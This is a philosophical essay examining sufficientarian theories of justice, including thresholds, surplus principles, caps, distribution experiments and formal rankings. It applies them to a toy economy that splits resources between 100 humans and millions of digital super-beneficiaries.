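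Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, distinguishes two kinds of sufficientarian who don't object to inequality above the threshold. Indifferent sufficientarians believe that inequalities among people who have enough are not unjust, while agnostic ones don't know or decline to judge. An agnostic can't recommend the split as just, since a later argument might show that the surplus should go elsewhere. Vandamme also warns about people who would keep more than enough for themselves while deciding that others need only enough. Humans deciding how to treat digital minds should take this warning seriously, because even under the split each human has five times the resources of each digital mind, and it would suit humans to believe that such differences don't matter.

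### Reasons that change at the threshold

Shields answers the indifference objection with the shift thesis. Prioritarians hold that the importance of giving someone one more unit of benefit declines smoothly as that person becomes better off. In the exact form of Shields's thesis, the rate of decline changes abruptly at the point where the person has enough.

Shields (2017), *Reply to Critics*, describes two ways such a change could come about. The first involves satiable reasons, meaning reasons we can meet completely. If someone needs money for a bus ticket, that reason for giving them money disappears once they have the fare, though there may be other reasons to give them more. The second involves two reasons that we can never meet completely. Suppose one reason for benefiting a person weakens the more they have, while another always has a weight of 5. The weakening reason is stronger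 while the person has little, but beyond some point the constant reason is stronger. That point is a threshold, even though neither reason contains one.

Shields treats the negative thesis as a special case of the shift thesis, in which the shift is from some distributive reasons to none. He thinks this version is wrong, but says he is "silent, if not agnostic" about which principle should replace it, and he readily accepts that a principle of sufficiency is only part of a theory of justice. By itself, the shift thesis only rules out treating people above the threshold exactly like people below it, so it doesn't determine which of the humans and digital minds in the toy economy should get the 499,900 units.

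It also leaves open how strongly the threshold protects anyone. Nielsen (2017) poses a dilemma about this in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*. If other moral reasons can outweigh the reason to lift people to the threshold, a strong enough fairness claim from someone at level 3 could defeat the claim of someone at 1.5 who needs 2 to have enough. Having enough is then one consideration among several, which seems a weak result for a sufficientarian. If nothing can outweigh the reason to lift people to the threshold, Nielsen thinks the view no longer differs from that of an egalitarian like Temkin who also cares about need, and it faces the same objections about extreme priority that Shields raises against his opponents.

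Shields chooses weighing. He doesn't believe there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose removal matters more than every other possible benefit. That seems sensible among humans but is riskier with super-beneficiaries, as a small change to the toy economy shows. Suppose one human is 0.1 units short, and a being's well-being is its resources divided by what it needs, so everybody on their threshold is at level 1. The missing 0.1 units would raise the human by a tenth of a level but a digital mind by a whole level. To protect the human, a benefit below the threshold has to count more than ten times as much as an equal benefit above it. If the digital minds were a thousand times as efficient as humans, the weight would have to exceed a thousand.

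### Nielsen's defence of the negative thesis

Nielsen thinks sufficientarians never needed the shift thesis, because the counterexamples to the negative thesis depend on an "illusion of numbers". If level 5 is enough, a person at level 5 has a stable income, decent housing, good health, an autonomous life and good schools for their children. A person at level 1,000 would need to have all this 200 times over, which Nielsen finds meaningless. We can imagine somebody with 200 times as much money, but critics of sufficientarianism rarely measure advantage in money alone.

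He argues that the steps from 1 to 5 and from 996 to 1,000 are numerically equal but not comparable in value, just as four loaves of bread mean something different to a hungry person than to a well-fed one. He concludes that above some absolute level of well-being, more resources don't benefit a person in any way relevant to justice, however much the person wants them.

Shields replies that numbers can't be an illusion above the threshold but meaningful below it. If we can compare how well off people are, we can use numbers to do it, and if we can't, it is unclear what "better off" means. His more damaging point is that denying that huge inequalities are possible above the threshold doesn't support the negative thesis, which claims that even huge inequalities don't matter once everyone has enough. Utilitarians, similarly, can't defend their principle by denying that slavery would maximize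 utility.

Super-beneficiaries make Nielsen's position harder to hold. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that lives a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Such a mind could have 200 times as much good life as a human by living through more subjective time, which is easier to picture than fitting that much good into eighty years. Nielsen can still insist that the extra centuries are irrelevant to justice, but that moral claim would need its own argument, because the puzzle about what the numbers stand for would no longer support it.

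The argument works quite well when applied to the humans, however. If 5,000 units do little more for a human than 1 unit, nobody wrongs that human by giving the other 4,999 to someone else. But this is a claim about what resources do for humans, and a utilitarian could make it too.

### Views with several thresholds

Another response to the indifference objection is to draw several lines instead of one. Benbaji's version, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, gives no special priority to the worse off among people who are between the same two neighbouring lines. He imagines two people in constant pain, Alice with five years to live and Bob with three, and a medicine that would give either of them one happy, pain-free year. Benbaji sees no reason to prefer Bob, although Bob is worse off, because both are badly off in the same way.

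The same rule applies above the top line, where Benbaji thinks the "purely utilitarian solution" should prevail. So his view includes a principle for the surplus, the one most favourable to super-beneficiaries. If the humans in the toy economy are above every line, they have no claim to resources that would do more good elsewhere.

But people who have enough might not always have enough. Benbaji discusses Jones and Smith, who have both had long and happy lives and now need the same life-saving drug. He holds that the need makes them badly off *now*, however good their lives have been as a whole. On this view, people who have enough can regain priority when they fall ill. In the toy economy, humans who live on exactly 1 unit each have no reserve for illness. A sufficientarian who agrees with Benbaji would have to give humans either some margin above 0.01% or a right to draw on the digital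 minds' surplus in emergencies.

Huseby, whose separate thresholds for survival and contentment came up in discussing the medicine case, suggested in 2020 that concerns of justice could stop at a level much higher than the one that is especially important to reach, as Hickey (2023) describes in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*. This makes the hospital case much less of a problem, since patients can have enough to live decently and still have claims of justice on the donation. It also lets humans claim more of the surplus. If justice stopped at one and a half times each being's need, the humans' minimum would rise from 100 to 150 units and the digital minds' from 500,000 to 750,000. The smallest permissible human share would still be only 0.015%, but the largest would fall from 50% to 25%.

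### Timmer's three claims

If sufficientarians can accept so many rules for the surplus, it is fair to ask what makes them all sufficientarians. Timmer answers with a new definition, which does without both the negative thesis and the shift thesis. It consists of three claims:

- The continuum claim is that having too little and having enough are ranges on a single scale of the same good.
- The priority claim is that we have reasons to put benefits in some ranges before benefits in others, and that these reasons are not merely instrumental.
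- The deficiency claim is that lower ranges have more priority.

Prioritarians reject the priority claim because they give weight to how badly off people are without dividing the scale into ranges. John Rawls accepts the priority claim but rejects the continuum claim, because his priorities hold between different goods. His theory puts basic liberties before equal opportunity, and equal opportunity before fair shares of resources.

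Timmer also uses the comparison with Rawls to answer the common objection that it is strange for a person to go from absolute priority to none on reaching the threshold. Timmer replies that the same thing happens in Rawls's theory to someone whose basic liberties become secure while other people's are not. Any theory that puts some benefits before others has such drops, so they are not a problem for sufficientarianism in particular. This reply is fair but limited, since a critic could conclude that Rawls's theory has the problem too.

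Timmer's definition of sufficientarianism leaves open how to divide the surplus. Sufficientarians may combine its three claims with any "range principle", Timmer's term for a rule for distributing benefits within a range. The principle can be egalitarian, prioritarian or utilitarian, and the negative thesis is another option. Nielsen complains that Shields's view might be indistinguishable from Temkin's, but this is not a problem under Timmer's definition, which counts Temkin as a sufficientarian for whom sufficiency plays a minor part. The drawback is that calling somebody a sufficientarian no longer indicates what they would do with the surplus.

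### What different principles do with the surplus

The toy economy allows a direct comparison of range principles. As before, well-being is resources divided by need, so a digital mind gains ten times as much well-being from each unit as a human does. Everybody gets enough first, and the chosen principle then divides the remaining 499,900 units.

| Principle for the surplus | Units per human | Units per digital mind | Human share |
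|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total well-being | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01% |
| Moderate priority for the worse off | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01% |
| Equal slices of the surplus per head | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.011% |
| Equal well-being | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| Equal totals for the two groups | 5,000 | 0.1 | 50% |

Maximizing total well-being gives the whole surplus to the digital minds, which produces exactly the split in question. Total well-being is then about 10 million, compared with 5.5 million if the humans take the surplus. Experimenters have offered laboratory participants a similar combination of a floor and the largest possible total.

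Giving priority to the worse off usually leads to the same result. Under the split, the humans are worse off, at level 1, while the digital minds are almost at level 2. But one more unit would raise either one human by one level or ten digital minds by one level each. The human should get it only if a gain at level 1 matters more than ten times as much as a gain at level 2, which requires the weight of a gain to fall very steeply as levels rise.

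Even equal well-being would do little for the humans, since it would put everyone just below level 2 and only double the human share, to 0.02%. The humans would do well only if the two groups counted as equal partners regardless of size. Sufficientarians, prioritarians and most egalitarians assign claims to individuals, so they would need a special reason to give 100 humans as much weight as 5 million digital minds.

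The principles agree because there are so many digital minds. Suppose there are only 1,000, with the same needs as before. Maximizing the total still gives the humans 0.01%. Equal well-being now gives them 50%, because both groups need 100 units. A prioritarian who halves the weight of a benefit whenever the recipient's level doubles would give them about 9%. Almost any principle that counts individuals comes close to the split when there are millions of digital minds, but only the utilitarian principle leads to it when there are few.

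A rule for the surplus can leave it unused. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, compares two views about natural resources. What she calls Conservative Sufficiency lets people use nature as they please provided that everyone, now and in the future, has enough. She defends Conservationist Sufficiency, which holds that only human need excuses damage to the environment and to other species, so the excuse ends once all humans have enough. Casal also mentions a possible view that secures enough for humans, rejects equality and priority, and reserves all spare resources for other species. With digital minds in place of other species, this is nearly the split between humans and digital minds considered here. Her own view supports a more cautious approach, in which neither humans nor digital minds use up resources merely because they are available. It is less clear how much this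 would restrict anyone in parts of the universe where there is nothing alive to harm.

### Caps on holdings

Limitarianism is the view that it is impermissible to have too much. Ingrid Robeyns named it, and Hickey argues that sufficientarians should adopt it, so that a theory of justice sets a maximum as well as a minimum on what people have. Between the two, people may hold resources that they couldn't have claimed as a right.

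One of the two main arguments for a ceiling is that the extremely rich could meet other people's urgent needs by giving up little that matters morally. This argument doesn't apply to the toy economy, where nobody has unmet needs. The other is that great wealth buys political power, through lobbying, campaign spending and control of the agenda, and so deprives everyone else of real influence. This argument applies fully to the split, because digital minds with 99.99% of resources could probably decide whether the humans keep the rest. Equal votes wouldn't help the humans much, since 100 humans among 5 million digital minds would have 0.002% of the votes.

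Hickey also suggests that a floor may already imply a ceiling. If 10 people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody can hold more than 12, which is their own 2 plus the 10 left over once everyone has 2. The same reasoning limits the digital minds as a group to 999,900 units. They get exactly that amount under the split, so this ceiling takes nothing from them, and a lower one would require a further argument.

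It also matters who the ceiling applies to. A cap on each individual's resources would bind humans first, because each of them needs and has more. A limit of half a unit per head would affect no digital mind but would push every human below the threshold. If digital minds could make more of themselves, the cap wouldn't limit their collective resources either, because each new mind would have its own allowance. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rapid creation as the reason they would probably come to outnumber humans. A cap on well-being would at least apply to the right individuals, but it is hard to say what would count as too much for a super-beneficiary that keeps gaining from more resources.

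A cap on the group works better. If digital minds together could hold no more than 90% of resources, humans would have 10%, the highest of the three levels that Bostrom and Shulman suggest. Each human would have 1,000 units, and each digital mind would have 0.18 instead of 0.2, still well above its threshold. Total well-being would fall by about 9%. No sufficientarian principle forbids this arrangement, and the political argument for a ceiling supports it. The drawback is that the rule treats each digital mind partly as a member of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mind's substrate makes no difference to its moral status.

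Philosophers since Hume have held that principles of justice apply only under moderate scarcity. Hickey suspects that Crisp's Beverly Hills case leaves readers unmoved because a world whose only problem is who gets the fine wine has no scarcity. This would not put the vast surplus that Shulman and Bostrom imagine beyond the scope of justice, because scarcity would remain. Hickey doubts that it would ever end even if there were only human wants to satisfy, and it could not end among minds that can always turn more resources into more well-being.

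### How much of the 99.99% is sufficientarian

Under the split, the digital minds in the toy economy hold 999,900 units. Their claim to have enough justifies 500,000 of these, about half of their 99.99% share. Whatever principle governs the surplus has to justify the other 499,900. If there were only 1,000 digital minds, sufficientarianism would justify 100 units, and the added principle would have to justify nearly everything they hold. Sufficientarianism explains why the human share can't fall below 0.01%, but not why it shouldn't rise.

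Sufficientarianism alone requires the 99.99% to 0.01% split at one population size, 9,999,000 digital minds. The two groups' needs then add up to exactly the 1,000,000 units available, so no other division between the groups can give everyone enough. With one more digital mind, no division could.

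## Experiments on dividing resources above a guaranteed floor

The rule behind the split in the toy economy gives everyone enough and then maximizes total well-being. Groups of students have been choosing something similar in laboratories since the 1980s. The experiments grew out of a disagreement between John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi over what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in society they would get. Harsanyi expected them to maximize utility for the group as a whole, while Rawls expected them to make the worst-off as well off as possible. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued that no philosopher can work out alone what a varied group would agree on, so they brought groups together and let them decide.

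### Four rules on offer

The experiments, first published in 1987, used groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students read about four rules for judging income distributions:

- make the lowest income as high as possible (Rawls's rule);
- make the average income as high as possible (Harsanyi's rule, roughly);
- make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a floor, which the group has to name;
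- make the average as high as possible while keeping the gap between richest and poorest within a limit, which the group also has to name.

Groups could also propose other rules. In most versions, each student first worked through practice problems for small sums of money. In one problem, the distribution with the highest average income, $26,000 a year, left the poorest with $6,000. The distribution with the highest floor, $13,000, had an average of $19,000. Requiring a floor of $10,000 gave an average of $23,500. After choosing, the student drew a slip from a bag to learn their income and was paid one real dollar for every $10,000 of it.

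The group then talked for about 25 minutes on average, and usually needed a unanimous secret ballot to adopt a rule. The experimenters applied the rule to a set of distributions the students hadn't seen, and assigned incomes to the students at random. If the group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 88 groups asked to choose a rule, 81 reached agreement. Of those, 63 (78%) chose the highest average with a floor, and only one chose Rawls's rule.

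| Version | Groups | Average with a floor | Average alone | Average with limited gap | Highest floor | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Losses from a $40 credit | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider spread of incomes | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider spread and losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earned income | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
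| All versions | 88 | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

One student wanted to be sure that "everyone at least has the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care," which is the negative thesis. But most groups cared about what people had above the floor. They wanted a high average because they hoped to earn well themselves, thought people should keep what they earn, or worried that a generous floor would discourage work.

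### Changing the stakes and the discussion

The experimenters expected the threat of losing money to draw attention to the floor. Instead, seven of the 22 groups that faced losses chose a rule without a guaranteed floor, and none chose Rawls's rule, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. This small sample shows no sign that higher stakes make people favour Rawls's rule.

Discussion made the floor rule more popular. At the start 57% of students ranked it first, and after the group decision 70% did. When the experimenters imposed the rule without any discussion, the number who ranked it first stayed at 25 of 50 after the announcement. The unanimous votes overstated agreement, since in about three quarters of the unanimous groups at least one member personally preferred a different rule.

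Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) reported the Polish sessions, which were a replication, separately in *Principles of Distributive Justice*. Polish students also ranked the floor rule first and Rawls's rule last. All seven groups that failed to agree were Polish, probably because the experimenters there ended the session at the first deadlock instead of letting the group keep talking. In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) set up a small experimental democracy to study the effect of social immobility. Participants in the experiment generally accepted stark inequality as long as it came with a strong income floor.

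In the earned-income version, students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and those who did well paid tax to bring the others up to the floor. This gives some evidence on whether an agreement made behind a veil of ignorance survives once people know who is strong. Support for the rule held up over three rounds. Low earners' output rose if their group had taken part in choosing the rule and fell if the experimenters had imposed it. These results give some reason to hope that the split would last, but the high earners never had the power to stop paying.

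### How high the groups set the floor

The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The 61 floors stated in dollars ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with a mean of $12,169. North American groups averaged about $10,900, a little above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated as the poverty level, and Polish groups averaged $19,733. Location and the members' general attitudes to redistribution together accounted for 57% of the variation, but those attitudes were weak predictors of which rule a group chose.

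It therefore seems quite possible for humans and digital minds to agree that humans should have a floor but disagree enormously about how high it should be. Bostrom and Shulman's suggestions for humanity's minimum differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

It is also unclear whether the students thought of a floor of $10,900 as a fixed standard of living or as a fraction of the average, which was about $21,000 in the standard practice problems. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that a fair floor depends on what a society can afford, and that a medieval village would never choose the equivalent of $10,000.

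The difference greatly affects the split, because a floor defined as a fraction of average resources can leave humans starving or very rich, depending on how many digital minds there are. Suppose the floor is half the average holding per individual. In the toy economy, which has 5 million digital minds, that is 0.1 units, a tenth of what a human needs. With only 1,000 digital minds, it would be about 455 units, and the humans together would get at least 4.5% of all resources.

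### Do people care about need as such?

Someone who votes for a floor may care about people having enough, or may just want to help the poorest. Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz separated these motives in *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle* (2026), which reports five experiments with 446 participants in Germany and Georgia. Participants first read how much a person needs each month to meet basic needs. Each then chose, without a veil of ignorance, one of three ways to divide money among themselves and four other people.

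In the German version this amount was 630. One option gave the two poorest people 430 and 280, leaving them 550 short in total. Another gave them 730 and 180, which put one of them above 630 and cut the total shortfall to 450, but left the poorest person with 100 less. When participants faced this kind of choice, 19% picked the option with the smaller total shortfall and 39% picked the one that was best for the poorest person.

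Only 9% of participants chose the need-based option in at least four of five tasks. Random choice would produce 4.5%, so the motive seems real but uncommon. Dohmen and colleagues put more emphasis on the share who chose it at least once, which they report as 34% in one passage and 48.6% in another. This is weak evidence, because someone choosing at random would have an 87% chance of doing so. Consistent need-based choosers were rarest in the most relevant setting, a field experiment where some recipients really were too poor to meet their basic needs. They made up 2.7% of participants there, compared with 24.4% of students in a Tbilisi laboratory.

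Participants also tended to reduce the total shortfall rather than the number of people below the line, which goes against the headcount rule. This favors humans, who take a lot of resources to save. In a repeated game where players needed each other to survive, many more of them met others' basic needs, including players who had otherwise been selfish. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's bargaining argument better than a sufficientarian one, since mutual dependence would protect humans only while digital minds had some use for them.

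A single threshold may be too simple. In studies by Alexander Max Bauer and colleagues, summarized on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, people who judged described cases gave the most weight to survival needs, followed by decency, belonging and autonomy. This looks more like Benbaji's series of thresholds than like one point called "enough".

### Threshold or priority?

Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,707 people in Japan to compare sufficientarianism directly with prioritarianism in *Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection*. Each respondent saw one of ten pairs of two-person societies. Both societies in a pair had the same total income, but only one divided it equally. Lines on the chart marked 2.5 million yen a year as enough for a "barely healthy and cultured life" and 4 million as enough for a healthy and cultured one.

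Two of the pairs came out much as sufficientarians would hope. When one person was rich and the other was below the lower line, most respondents who had a preference wanted equality. When both were above the upper line, as in Crisp's Beverly Hills case, more people preferred the unequal society than the equal one. (Strictly speaking, this is odd on either theory. With the total fixed, a prioritarian should prefer equality and a believer in the negative thesis shouldn't mind either way.)

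Over all ten cases, however, the statistical model based on priority for the worse off fitted slightly better than the one based on thresholds. Inoue and colleagues compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra variables, so lower scores are better. The priority model scored 9,595.4 and the threshold model 9,598.4. They conclude only that one cannot claim the threshold model fits better.

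Even that may be too favourable to prioritarianism. The "priority" model recorded only whether each income was below both lines, between them or above them, so it treated everyone below 2.5 million yen as equally badly off. A prioritarian would also care about differences within each band. The winning model is a mixture that gives more weight to the worse off but uses the thresholds to define who is worse off. It resembles the views with several ranges that Benbaji and Timmer describe.

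Respondents also reacted more strongly to inequality across the upper line, set at the average Japanese income, than across the lower one, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. If people in a rich country think "enough" means close to an ordinary income, a floor at bare subsistence won't satisfy them.

### Would the same rule support the split?

If humans and digital minds adopted the students' favourite rule, then on a natural reading humans would get their floor and super-beneficiaries the surplus. In the toy economy, this outcome is exactly the split.

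But the students voted on average *income*. When a fixed stock of resources is divided, average holdings are the same however it is split, so the rule as they understood it doesn't settle who should get the surplus. It favours digital minds only if they would use the resources to produce more, or if "average" means average well-being. The students never had to decide whether a dollar should go to someone merely because that person would enjoy it ten times as much. Their reasons for wanting a high average, such as rewarding effort and letting people keep their earnings, don't obviously apply to a mind whose claim to resources rests on being very good at turning them into well-being.

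An experimenter could test this by giving some participants more benefit per token than others. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) already used parts of such a design, giving players in an unequal three-person network individual need thresholds that they had to meet to survive in the game. All the studies described here asked humans to divide things among humans, mostly for sums too small to change anyone's life.

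The veil also makes it hard to tell fairness from caution. A student who votes for a floor may think that destitution is unjust, or may want protection against drawing the wrong slip. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no link between students' attitudes to risk and their wish for a floor. However, *Biases in choices about fairness* cites other studies in which people who dislike risk also tend to dislike inequality, and *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* presents a method for separating the two attitudes.

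With digital minds behind the veil, the two motives can lead to different choices. Someone with an equal chance of being any individual in the toy economy has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being human. The humans' floor takes 100 units, which would raise 100 humans by one level each or add 1,000 levels among the digital minds. A chooser who wanted the best expected outcome for themselves would abolish the floor. A cautious one would keep it only if they counted the loss to a human without a floor as more than ten times as bad as its size in levels. That weighting isn't unreasonable if the loss means starving, but it is a demanding condition for insurance against something so unlikely. Anyone who supports the floor because it is wrong to leave people destitute can do so regardless of their own chance of being human.

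## Formal rankings when digital minds also need enough

The students' favourite rule works only if there are enough resources to bring everyone up to the floor. When there aren't, it can't rank the options, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga note in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (2021). They and other economists have worked out complete rankings, which compare any two distributions, including those that leave somebody below the floor. They also prove which axioms, or basic requirements, lead to each ranking, so a reader who dislikes a ranking can see which axioms they could reject.

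Digital minds could easily cause such scarcity. With 5 million of them in the toy economy, (C) is the only one of Shulman and Bostrom's three policies that gives everyone enough. If the number of digital minds rises to 20 million while the 1,000,000 units and the 100 humans stay the same, the digital minds need 2,000,000 units at 0.1 units each, which is twice the total available.

### Counting heads

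The headcount rule has the simplest formula. If n(a) is the number of individuals who have enough in distribution a, then a is at least as good as b whenever n(a) ≥ n(b). Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, measure well-being from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest levels an individual can reach. They prove that the headcount rule is the only consistent and complete ranking that satisfies four axioms:

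- Monotonicity: making some individuals better off and nobody worse off is never a change for the worse.
- Separability: a comparison depends only on the individuals whose well-being differs between the two distributions.
- Absolute individual improvement: if a is better than b, then raising one individual to the top of the scale in a can't make a the worse of the two, whatever happens to that individual in b.
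- Prioritarian threshold: there is some level such that having everyone exactly on it is better than having one individual below it and all the others on any other shared level, however high.

A utilitarian has to reject the third axiom, although it looks harmless. Suppose option a is better than option b because one person gains a lot from a and another loses a little. If we then raise the first person to the top in a and almost to the top in b, they gain very little from a, but the second person still loses as much as before. The utilitarian ranking can then reverse, which the axiom doesn't allow.

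The four axioms imply that it makes no difference who has enough, so the headcount rule can't favour humans as such. With 20 million digital minds, policy (B) can bring 10,000,000 of them up to the threshold. Policy (C) sets aside 100 units for the humans and can bring 9,999,000 digital minds up with the rest, for a total of 9,999,100 individuals. The rule therefore ranks (B) higher, since 900 more individuals have enough, and humans get nothing. Half of the digital minds also get nothing, because an even split would give each only 0.05 units, which is below the threshold.

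As in the medicine case, the rule provides first for those who need the fewest resources to have enough. Humans lose out only because they need more than digital minds do, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that a digital mind would need fewer resources than a human to subsist. If each digital mind needed 2 units, the rule would provide for all 100 humans first and then for 499,950 digital minds.

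The usual objection to counting heads is that a transfer from the worse off to the better off can count as an improvement. In an example from Alcantud and his co-authors, the threshold is 1/2, one person is at 3/8 and another is at 1/4. Giving everything the second person has to the first leaves them at 5/8 and 0. One more person now has enough, so the transfer is an improvement under the headcount rule. The rule therefore violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard requirement in welfare economics that favours transfers from the better off to the worse off. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, calls this objection the inverted priority objection.

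Such transfers are more tempting when each digital mind needs few resources. Suppose a human has half a unit, which is half of what they need, and 50 digital minds each have 0.09 units, which is 90% of what they need. The human's half unit is exactly enough to give all 50 what they need, so the headcount rule would require taking it.

### Measuring shortfalls

Knight thinks sufficientarians can escape the objection by caring how close individuals get to the threshold as well as how many reach it. Bossert and colleagues provide a formula for this. Let u be an individual's lifetime well-being, and let g be a function that rises with u and gives more weight to gains the further below the threshold they occur. To compare two distributions:

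1. Add up g(u) − d for everyone below the threshold. The distribution with the higher sum is better.
2. If the sums are equal, add up g(u) − c for everyone at or above the threshold. The distribution with the higher sum is better.

Below the threshold, g never exceeds d, so each individual without enough lowers the first sum. The number c matters when the population size can change. Because the second step only breaks ties, the ranking gives lexical priority to those below the threshold. Unlike the headcount rule, it satisfies the strong Pareto principle, under which any gain to one individual is an improvement if nobody loses.

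If d is just large enough, an individual barely below the threshold hardly affects the sum. If d is larger, everyone below the threshold also incurs a fixed penalty, and as this penalty grows the ranking approaches the headcount rule. Bossert and colleagues show that any fixed penalty brings back some of the problem with transfers. If someone exactly at the threshold gives a little to someone below it who stays below it, the ranking counts this as a change for the worse because two people are now below the threshold.

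Each of the 20 million digital minds again has a level equal to its resources divided by its need, and its shortfall is how far that level is below 1. The table shows the best division of the 1,000,000 units for each way of counting shortfalls.

| What the ranking minimizes | Level of each human | Level of the digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Number without enough | 0 | 1 for half, 0 for half |
| Sum of shortfalls | 0 | 0.5 on average, nobody above 1 |
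| Sum of squared shortfalls | 0 | 0.5 each |
| Sum of fifth powers of shortfalls | 0.11 | 0.5 each |
| Largest shortfall first | 0.5 | 0.5 each |

The humans do badly because a unit of resources still does ten times as much for digital minds. Squaring the shortfalls makes a small gain to someone with nothing count twice as much as the same gain to someone halfway to the threshold. For the humans to get anything, it would have to count ten times as much, which requires raising the shortfalls to a power above about 4.3. Even a rule that always reduces the largest shortfall first gives each human only half of what they need, so all the humans die if each needs the whole unit to survive.

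Every row of the table except the first depends on the assumption that having half of what you need makes you half as well off as having enough. That is false in Frankfurt's medicine case, because a patient who needs five units gets no benefit from four. If half rations are also useless here, every row gives the same result as the headcount rule.

The calculation also assumes that a human with nothing and a digital mind with nothing are equally badly off, which seems doubtful. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) note in *Artificial Persons* that an artificial person could restore itself from a perfectly preserved earlier copy. A digital mind without electricity may only be paused, but a human without food suffers and dies. If starvation took a human below level −9, one unit of resources would spare them more than ten levels of shortfall, and even the plain sum would favour feeding them. So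 a shortfall rule can protect the human floor when resources are scarce only if human deprivation is much worse than digital deprivation.

### Different bundles for different minds

Humans and digital minds need different things as well as different amounts. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci's *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) gives each individual a yes-or-no grade for having enough and derives rankings of whole societies from the grades. The rules allow several minimal bundles, and an individual passes by having at least as much of everything as one of them contains. Three axioms characterize these rules: having more never lowers a grade, an individual's grade doesn't depend on what others have, and the same bundle gets the same grade whoever has it.

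The same bundle gets the same grade whoever has it. If we listed one minimal bundle with food and shelter for humans and another with processors and electricity for digital minds, a human with plenty of processors and no food would therefore also pass. *Haves and Have-Nots* has the same difficulty, since it counts the individuals whose consumption falls within a single "sufficient set" that applies to everyone. We can avoid the problem by describing the bundles as capabilities, such as being able to live another year in good condition, and then working out what each kind of mind needs for them. Basili and colleagues define their bundles as combinations of capability levels, so their framework allows this.

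They also cover cases where some individuals don't have enough, measuring how many steps each one is from the nearest minimal bundle. Their rankings then minimize either the average gap or the largest gap first. They also ask who should choose the thresholds, which most sufficientarians neglect. Simple majority voting with an odd number of voters gives nobody a reason to misstate their view, if each voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. This result is useful for a human committee, but it doesn't protect against a voter who makes a million copies of itself, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many votes such an entity should have.

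### Adding individuals

So far, this assumes a fixed population, but somebody will decide how many digital minds to create. Population ethicists handle such decisions with a critical level, the level of well-being at which adding an individual makes the world neither better nor worse. In the second step of the formula, c is the value of g at the critical level.

Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level can't be below the threshold. If it were, adding someone between the two levels would be an improvement for the group below the threshold. Since that group has absolute priority, adding this person with too little would be better than adding the same person with more than enough, which is absurd. So adding anyone who will have too little makes things worse, even if their life is well worth living, and no benefit to those who have enough can make up for this loss.

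For the toy economy, this means creating at most 9,999,000 digital minds, the number that can all have enough beside the humans, but not necessarily that many. If the critical level equals the threshold, minds with exactly enough add nothing to the second sum, so it would be better to have fewer minds with more each. If benefits above the threshold count by the square root of the level, it is best to have about 2.5 million digital minds with four times what they need. If the weight of benefits doesn't fall at all, it is best to have a single super-beneficiary that gets everything beyond the humans' share. The humans stay at 1 unit each in all these cases.

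The headcount rule, which Alcantud and his co-authors apply only to a fixed population, gives a much worse answer if we extend it to the creation of new minds. It ranks a world with 10,000,000 contented digital minds and 100 starving humans above one where 9,999,000 digital minds and all 100 humans have enough, because the first has 900 more individuals with enough. Minimizing the number who have too little avoids this. The two rules are equivalent for a fixed population, but they can rank worlds differently when someone can make new minds.

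Critical-level rankings have their own well-known problem, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. They can rank creating one miserable mind above creating many minds whose lives are good but below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, adding one mind at level −1, whose life is worse than having no experiences at all, creates a shortfall of 2, while adding 21 minds at level 0.9 creates a total shortfall of 2.1. By a plain sum of shortfalls, creating the miserable mind is therefore better. Giving deep shortfalls more weight raises the number from 21 but doesn't remove the problem. The sadistic conclusion differs from the better-known repugnant conclusion, which is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives.

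Bossert and colleagues find that their rankings avoid both conclusions only if the threshold is exactly zero, where a life is as good as having no experiences, and the critical level is above zero. But a threshold of zero guarantees humans almost nothing. Anyone who sets the threshold for both humans and digital minds at a decent life, let alone a fantastically good one, has to accept the sadistic conclusion or give up this kind of ranking.

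### When the threshold takes everything

Knight's main complaint is about lexical priority, which he considers excessive. He sets the threshold at 100 and offers four choices:

- One person at 200 and another at 99, or both at 100.
- Ten people at 200 and one at 99, or all eleven at 100.
- Hard-working "saints" at 200 and "sinners" at 99, or saints at 100 and sinners at 200, when the saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90.
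- Three people at 200, 200 and 99, or at 300, 100 and 100.

Lexical priority requires the second option every time, because it brings everyone up to 100. Knight finds each of these results hard to believe. Crisp would reply that only non-trivial benefits have absolute priority, and that the step from 99 to 100 is trivial. Knight answers that a non-trivial benefit may be barely larger than a trivial one, so a tiny increase in size would take a benefit from counting for very little to outweighing all benefits above the threshold.

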